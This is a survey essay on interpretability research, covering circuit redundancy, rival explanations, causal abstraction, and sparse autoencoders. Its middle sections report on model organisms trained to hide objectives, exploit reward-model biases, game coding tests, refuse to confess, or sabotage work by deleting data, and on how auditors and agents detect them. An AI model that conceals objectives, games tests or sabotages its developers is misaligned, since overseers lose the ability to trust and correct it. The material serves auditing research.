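Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two kinds of redundancy with a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the breakage is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock hits first, it *preempts* Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Researchers have found preemption in language models, where "backup" attention heads take over when the usual heads are disabled. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Usually the effects of several components add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference. The OR network is an extreme case, but a milder version arises whenever two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one then changes little, so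 a researcher who keeps only components with large effects will discard both neurons.

A null result from one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. Patching in both directions helps and takes little extra work. *Noising* copies an activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, to see whether the right answer disappears. *Denoising* copies an activation the other way, to see whether the right answer returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two on simple logic gates. With an OR gate, noising one input changes nothing because the other input still works, but denoising one input restores the answer. With an AND gate, which needs both inputs, noising either input removes the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

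Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that this can miss inputs to OR gates. The smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output contains every input to each AND gate but only one arbitrary input to each OR gate. Their method patches by both noising and denoising and compares the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find contribute additively. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

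### Counting the rivals

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively to find out how many explanations can fit one network. The first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. The intermediate steps differ, so a network that used one method would not be using the other.

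The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 did not count as a new labelling.

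They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each candidate with an *interchange intervention*: they ran the network on a second input, copied the chosen neurons' activations into the run on the first input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. The search found 159 placements of these values with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

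In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

These counts depend on several choices. The circuit test compares only outputs on ordinary inputs, like the first row of the table above, so a more demanding test would eliminate some of the 85 circuits. The same formula in two places counts as two explanations, which matters to someone who wants to edit the network but perhaps not to someone who only wants to know its algorithm. The networks were tiny, and each learned a single logic gate. When the researchers trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four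 gates. Language models learn many tasks, which gives some reason to hope that they allow fewer competing explanations.

Later work suggests that the problem persists in larger models, though unevenly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for a language model's answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. An explanation of a confident answer may therefore be easier to establish.

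Rival explanations can also each be true of a different network, even when the networks behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right. Researchers then used interchange interventions, with a 90% success threshold, to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer in each network. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

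### When the translation does the work

Interchange interventions belong to a framework called *causal abstraction*. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if there is a translation between the two under which interventions on one match interventions on the other. A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an *alignment map*. They usually restrict this map to linear functions such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that restriction, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without it.

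They proved that any algorithm for a task can then align perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The order of the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
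- The network solves the task.

If a layer retains everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible map can do the algorithm's computing itself. It can read the input off the layer, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and set activations that make the later layers produce the right output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by also finding alignments in networks that couldn't do the task. One algorithm for the indirect-object task has a variable that records the order of the two names. With a flexible map, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Another Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map aligned it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The flexible map therefore fails the same randomisation test as guided backpropagation.

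Causal abstraction can still be useful, because the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn one that generalises. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Linear maps also followed the 410-million-parameter model's real performance much more closely than nonlinear maps did, and came near perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify inferring from this that the model stores the variable linearly. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned some of the task too.

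An older result shows that linearity is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a toy network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes *x* to the output.

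If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 3, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. A researcher would expect exactly this effect from the direction that carries *x*. But the first unit's value differed by 2 between the two inputs, and the patch changed the output by adding half of that difference to the dormant second unit.

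Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. An optimiser searched one MLP layer for the direction that best changed which name the model preferred. Patching along that direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. But replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference, which would be surprising if the layer carried the signal. The researchers then removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output. This should have made little difference if the direction was genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. That effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

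In the toy network, the choice of coordinates partly determines which direction counts as faithful, because rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction the faithful one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

### Six steps from a finding to a mechanism

The examples so far go wrong at different points. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretability with neuroscience and distinguishes six steps at which researchers tend to claim more than they have shown.

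| Step | Mistaken inference that it blocks |
|---|---|
| Measurement | "The method shows this structure, so the network has it however one measures." |
| Explanatory object | "We found something in single neurons, so the behaviour is organised by single neurons." |
| Represented or used | "We can decode this information, so the network uses it." |
| Causal relevance or causal role | "Changing this component changes the behaviour, so we know what the component does." |
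| Organisation | "We know what each part does, so we know how the parts depend on one another." |
| Invariance | "This mechanism holds here, so it holds in other networks and conditions." |

*Measurement* affects every later step. In one experiment, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* disabled the same neurons by setting them to zero and, separately, by giving them activations from other inputs. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for those neurons. Reporting that a neuron "mattered under ablation" is therefore incomplete without naming the ablation method.

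For the *explanatory object*, Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Researchers could still decode task details from a population of neurons there after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those details. Someone who studied only the excluded neurons would have missed this. The level of description is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by checking whether a neighbouring level explains the behaviour better.

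The distinction in the third step is already familiar from probes. Many parts of a person's visual system contain information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how the person categorises it.

It is easy to mistake *causal relevance* for *causal role*, because an intervention feels conclusive. When researchers briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet the bird recovers its song after they destroy the region permanently. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does. Disabling an attention head in a language model can instead understate what the head normally did, because later components partly compensate for its loss. To establish a role, researchers need to say what operation the component performs and predict which intermediate quantities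 will change, and which won't, when they disturb it.

A study of mice shows how to investigate *organisation*. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of the motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The two sides were rather like A and B with a connection between them. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

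The last step, *invariance*, can lead researchers to reconsider what they use as the explanation. SAEs trained separately on the same kind of data may find different individual features, but the subspaces those features occupy can be reproducible. In that case, the subspace is the better candidate for an explanation.

These principles come from a position paper, and Hu and colleagues don't measure how many errors following them would prevent. They also leave open the problem that two explanations may pass all six steps and still disagree.

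### Choosing among explanations that fit equally well

More varied interventions are the most direct way to distinguish between explanations that have passed the same tests, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports tests of all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each extra head doubles the number of subsets, so 40 heads would have more than a trillion. Mueller therefore suggests a greedy search that adds components to the tested set one at a time. Mueller also suggests activating components that are normally inactive, as well as disabling active ones.

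New inputs can distinguish between explanations that fit the results of interventions on the old inputs equally well. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name countries. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a question about rivers should activate only the geographical neuron. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues changed the names in the indirect-object task and exposed maps that had adapted to particular names.

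Explanations can also be tested by changing inputs in ways that should make no difference. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes guarantees of stability. An unstable circuit is a poor basis for a general claim, but stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a method with a consistent bias could return the same wrong circuit every time.

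When explanations remain tied, researchers can compare their other qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two studies that produced apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, even though the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. They collect *explanatory virtues*, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. Three of these matter most for choosing between explanations:

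- *Simplicity* has several versions, including the number of entities that an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.
- *Fruitfulness* is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they proposed it. *Accuracy* is the same measure for the data they already had.
- An explanation *E* is *hard to vary* if small edits don't improve its score, log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc is accuracy and *k* is complexity. With both terms in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the observed data more than 2²⁰ times as probable, or about a million times.

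In the OR network, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are equally accurate on ordinary inputs, so choosing the simplest means choosing {A} or {B}, which are both incomplete. Replacing A with B leaves the score of {A} unchanged, which is a warning sign because a good explanation should be hard to vary. Testing for fruitfulness identifies {A, B} as the complete circuit, but only if the new data include interventions on single nodes.

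Simplicity is the least secure of the three as a guide to truth. Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, and training doesn't necessarily produce a simple network. Méloux and colleagues found that a preference for sparse circuits could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. Researchers often can't require exact minimality, because finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. But if circuits don't have to be minimal, anyone can create a new faithful circuit by adding a variable that does nothing to an existing one. Some rival explanations are therefore trivial variants, which researchers should group together before counting rivals.

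### When several explanations are acceptable

A pragmatist can reply that none of this matters if the surviving explanations agree on every question anyone needs to answer. Méloux and colleagues offer the comparison of classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They also recall that Wu and colleagues answered Makelov's criticism by arguing that a direction found by optimisation is still useful if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour.

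The reply works when the questions are fixed and someone has checked the answers. A company that only wants to predict Y from X can use either circuit, {A} or {B}. But if Y is a harmful behaviour that the company wants to remove, the choice matters because the two circuits imply different repairs. An engineer who trusts {A} will disable A and expect the behaviour to stop, but it will continue through B.

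Something similar happens when researchers edit facts in language models. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored that fact. How the edit works doesn't matter if the only test is whether the model now gives the new answer. But other researchers had found that such edits often fail to change logically related facts. Anyone who believed they had corrected the stored fact would have expected those to change too.

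The comparison with mechanics also overstates what researchers know about circuits. Physicists can prove that their two formulations are equivalent, whereas researchers usually know only that two circuits give the same results on the inputs they have tested. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the consequences when someone submits an explanation as evidence. It compares circuits produced by different but defensible analysis choices and reports that they are not functionally interchangeable. An auditor who received one of them could reach a conclusion that another would not support.

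The pragmatist's condition is reasonable but takes work to meet. A developer who plans to disable a component should work out what each surviving explanation predicts will happen, then disable the component in the network and check. If the predictions differ, at least one of the explanations is unfit for that use, even if their earlier predictions matched. The developer can't run this test if the planned use involves something nobody can yet produce, such as a future model.

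## Can deliberately trained test models validate a method?

Researchers need to check whether their methods would expose a dangerous AI model before one appears. They can test the methods on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests.

Interpretability researchers otherwise have few known answers to test methods against. If a method reports that an ordinary chat model has a hidden tendency, nobody can look up whether the report is right, because training doesn't produce a list of what the model learned. Shi and colleagues used compiled programs with known circuits, and some researchers test SAEs on artificial data with known features, but neither is much like a chat model.

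To test a method with a model organism, one group trains a flaw into a model and usually also trains the model not to admit to it. Investigators who don't know what the flaw is then examine the model with the method, and the score is how often they name the flaw correctly. This score measures whether the method leads people to the right conclusion about the model's behaviour, but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly, because even the group that trained the model doesn't know how the network produces that behaviour.

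### A game with a hidden objective

Much later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training in place of human judges, have biases that the chat model may learn to exploit for high scores. The team first trained a chat model on documents describing about fifty such biases, for example towards answers that recommend films or put chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal its objective, but left five biases out of this later training. If the model exploited those five as well, it had probably learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just how to exploit the biases it was trained on in the second stage.

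Four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective investigated it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed.

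The exercise shows that investigators can uncover a concealed objective, but it provides little evidence about which method led them to it. Only one of the four teams was denied the data, so nobody can separate the effect of the data from the skill of the team. The same teams cannot repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

AI agents can play the game repeatedly because each run starts afresh. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same game, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting the network. A single agent won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But the researchers had also used this game to develop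 the agent, so the results may overstate its ability.

Rebuilding the model organism changed which methods worked. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler procedure. In the original exercise, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero in the replication. An SAE did find a feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents describing them, but in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether a team would have recognised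 what the feature meant.

### Fifty-six organisms

AuditBench was a response to the shortage of deliberately trained test models. It contains 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. To plant the behaviours, the researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and the other half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained the model to copy evasive answers, and the harsher one also penalised confessions.

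An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. Using only ordinary chat, it guessed the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped most on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the harsher training, they lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

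A tool can also produce useful evidence that the agent doesn't use. One model organism, when it couldn't solve a programming problem, wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. An SAE gave the agent a useful clue by finding features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An AuditBench score therefore measures how a particular tool and agent perform together on a particular set of targets. Because every target has a planted behaviour, the score can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

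### From planted flaws to natural ones

Even if a method finds nearly every planted flaw, a developer can expect it to find accidental flaws only by assuming that both kinds share the features the method relies on. This assumption fails if the method detects traces of the planting, if ordinary training spreads a flaw more thinly through the network, or if the planting damaged the model in ways that affect the method. Real auditors may also lack help that the test's investigators had, such as a clean copy of the model for comparison or the knowledge that the model has a flaw.

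There is good evidence that planting can leave traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts, took the activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference

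δ = *h*(organism) − *h*(original).

Adding a multiple of the activation difference δ to the organism's activations made it write text resembling its training data. One organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced text headed "Cake Baking Method". An agent with access to these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat. The researchers suspect that these traces come from overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour as well.

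Whether such traces inflate scores depends on how researchers plant the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. The behaviours were treating false facts about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, with about a billion parameters each.

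The researchers trained some organisms on example conversations, some on documents, and some by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. They did each of these with and without unrelated data mixed in, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they reran the DPO stage of OLMo's own training with the behaviour worked into its data, which is closer to how a flaw might arise in practice. They made 61 organisms in all, and adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, those with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "students", each of which learned the behaviour by imitating the answers of an organism built on the other base model, or of a model merely instructed to behave that way.

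They then scored four interpretability methods. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The *logit lens* translates activations from the middle of a network into words, and the *Jacobian lens* does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers. The fourth method was steering with activation differences, as Minder and colleagues had done. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

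The scores for activation oracles moved a long way:

| How the organism acquired the behaviour | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods together | 41.1% |
| DPO within OLMo's own training stage, or its equivalent for Gemma | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating an organism trained by DPO | 5.6% |

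Results from the other methods also varied widely, but these methods often ranked the training methods differently, and the rankings also differed between the two base models. Submarine organisms trained on synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on existing data, although they showed the behaviour just as often. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference to the cake organisms, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

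Mixing in unrelated data, as Minder and colleagues had proposed, was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracles' score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The strongest results also generally required a clean model for comparison, which auditors of a real model often don't have.

These were tiny models with harmless quirks, so we can learn little about larger models from the percentages. But the results varied enough between recipes to undermine a claim based on only one. Testing oracles only on directly trained organisms would have given a figure of 41%, while testing them only on students of DPO organisms would have given 6%, even though both groups of models displayed the behaviours about equally often.

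### What makes an organism valid

Knowing that scores depend on the recipe doesn't tell anyone which recipe to trust. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose judging an organism by three criteria, each measured against the model it came from:

- *Installed behaviour.* The organism should show the flaw on prompts that contain the trigger, such as a patient's age, and rarely on matching prompts without it.
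- *Preserved capability.* It should still do about as well on exams of general and specialist knowledge, and an AI judge should rate its conversation about as highly.
- *Naturalness.* A judge who sees step-by-step solutions to maths problems should be unable to tell the organism's from the original's, which means guessing right about 50% of the time. The activation differences that Minder and colleagues studied should also contain no words that give the flaw away.

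All eleven earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured the installed behaviour. Four explicitly reported tests of knowledge, one tested the naturalness of the model's reasoning, and one tested the naturalness of its activations. None fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation. According to the review, the hidden-objectives exercise, AuditBench and the Lottery measured only behaviour. This slightly understates the last two, since AuditBench includes a check on instruction-following and, in the Lottery, Szablewski and colleagues checked a sample of outputs for basic coherence.

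The unmeasured damage could be considerable. In one published set of model organisms, trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car, conversation quality fell to 85.7% of the original model's score and the naturalness of reasoning to 46.7%. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of this damage. Organisms that recovered more capability also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens.

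Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from the Lottery, where success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. So a badly made organism can make a method look worse than it is, whereas traces of the planting make it look better. A developer can't correct for both by marking every score down.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues built medical organisms with biases about patients' gender, age or race. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in organisms that kept more of their conversational quality (−0.40). These correlations don't show that repairing an organism would change what a method finds in it.

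To make better organisms, the paper recommends DPO over training on examples, and then merging the result with the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(organism),

where *W* stands for the weights and *q* lies between 0 and 1. In one organism with the age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while at 0.6 it became too rare to count as installed. The paper advises against mixing in chat data, because this made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. In one case, the models had picked up a habit of writing in bullet points.

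The criteria treat closeness to the original model as a sign of realism. That is a sensible way to catch damage, but a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training might come with large changes elsewhere in the model, which an organism merged back towards its original would lack. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers could optimise for these measures without making their organisms more realistic.

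Consistency may also be a criterion for a good test model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times. Leading commercial models rarely contradicted themselves, but fine-tuned model organisms often did, including on AI safety. If an organism takes a different position each time, it is hard to say what its "hidden objective" would be, and failing to find one may not be a flaw in the method.

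### What an easy test can show

An unrealistically easy test is still worth running, because there is little reason to expect a method that can't find an obvious flaw to find a subtle one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the audits that Anthropic conducts before releasing a model and cites in its risk argument. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to evade the audit. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and for two benign ones. A human auditor, who didn't know which was which, then had two hours to classify all five.

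He classified all five models correctly. Someone flipping a coin for each model would do so once in 32 attempts on average, so the result is encouraging, but the game included only five models. It also doesn't show how well the audit would work against subtle sabotage, trained concealment, or a model that recognises the audit as a test.

In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, a failure on an easy case. It had almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The human found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This failure is therefore evidence against relying on the agent's summaries, but not against its ability to provoke and recognise sabotage.

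For a failure to count against a method, the test must also have been easy for that method. A test model with damaged language may be easy to catch by chatting with it but hard to read with a logit lens. The investigators must have used the method competently too, which is hard to establish because of the tool-to-agent gap.

Honesty steering, which pushes a model towards truthful answers, seems to meet these conditions for failure in AuditBench. It cut the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% and hurt performance even on the easiest group of models. This was fairly clearly because steered models often confessed to flaws they didn't have, and the agent pursued the false leads. Yet when Wang and colleagues gave a similar tool to a different agent, the tool helped uncover the race bias in their medical organisms. The AuditBench results give developers a good reason not to add honesty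 steering to the AuditBench agent by default, but they don't show that the technique is useless in audits.

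## When should an interpretability method be retired?

Dropping honesty steering from one auditing agent is a small decision, because the agent keeps its other tools. Deciding whether to keep working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a larger one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then announced in 2025 that research into them was no longer a priority. In December 2025, the same team released a large new collection of SAEs for other researchers to use. The two decisions are consistent, because a method can fail at one job and still be worth using for another. It is harder to say what evidence should end a method's use for a particular job.

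### The hope behind sparse autoencoders

SAEs are based on the *superposition hypothesis*, which proposes that a network represents more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. This is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at once. An activation vector *x* is then a sum

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where the *f*s are the directions of the concepts and most of the *a*s are zero. Nobody knows these directions, so an SAE learns its own, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ. For each input, its encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, and its decoder adds up the directions in those amounts to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises the average of

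‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which tends to reduce the number of features active at once. λ sets the balance between the two. Some later designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

Researchers hoped that the learned directions would match those the network itself uses. If they did, researchers could list what the network represents, including things nobody had thought to look for. Marks, whose team at Anthropic ran the hidden-objectives exercise, observed that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a network.

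But the training objective doesn't measure whether features match concepts, so a worse description can get a better score. Suppose a network has one direction for "this word begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". Both have length 1, and both are active at strength 1 when the network reads "snake". An SAE that learned these two directions would use two features for the word, with a total penalty of 2λ. Another SAE could replace the snake direction with one halfway between the two. This feature alone, at strength √2, would reconstruct "snake" equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The second SAE scores better, but its "begins with S" feature is inactive for a word that begins with S. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. In the 2025 post that announced DeepMind's decision, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list it among the flaws of real SAEs.

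It was also unclear how good a score had to be. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) admits to "significant tactical errors" during this period. The team had found designs with less reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but eliminating the error was unrealistic, and nobody could say what merely reducing it would allow researchers to do.

A second common score measures how readable the features are. One language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Smith and colleagues point out that averaging this score over all features can mislead. In their extreme example, most of an SAE's features each respond to one particular pair of words and are easy to describe, so the average is high even though a few unreadable features do almost all the reconstruction. They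 recommend also weighting each feature by how often it is active.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a task that people cared about and could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests that users disguise with *jailbreaks*, texts that trick a chat model into answering. The final test would include new jailbreaks.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few features, each standing for a concept, should be less likely to do so.

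The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as the number of words in it. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and new innocuous requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

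The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected it to do better. The SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

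In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. On familiar prompts, this probe was about 0.002 worse than one trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 worse, or 0.039 worse with an SAE trained further on chat data. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

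SAEs did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. This cleanup helped the linear probe too, so the results slightly understate what SAEs contributed. But the test could not have shown that SAE probes were better, because the baseline's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement.

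### Harder tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as recognising whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They then made the tasks harder in ways that might occur in a real project.

The researchers imagined an engineer who already has five probing methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each task, the engineer picks the method that does best on one set of held-out examples, then measures its AUC on another. They ran this procedure with the five methods alone and again with SAE probes added. The difference in AUC measures how much adding SAE probes helps the engineer. This design avoids a common way of overstating a new method's performance, which is to try many versions and report whichever did best on the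 final test.

With plenty of data, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, or made one answer as rare as 5%. The engineer chose SAE probes for up to 40 of these harder tasks, but average performance did not improve meaningfully at any level of difficulty. In another experiment, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make the held-out examples unreliable for choosing the best method, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE did not help.

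They also tested eight tasks in which the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these tasks, as they had in DeepMind's experiment. SAE probes did better on some individual tasks, but an engineer who can't predict which ones gains nothing on average by using them.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found simpler ways to do some tasks for which SAEs had looked promising. For instance, they could find accidental patterns in a dataset by reading the ordinary texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores. Smith and colleagues thought this would probably have worked on their data too, but they weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes.

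### Random features with similar scores

A method that loses to a linear probe may still have found the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the right features, using artificial data whose features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

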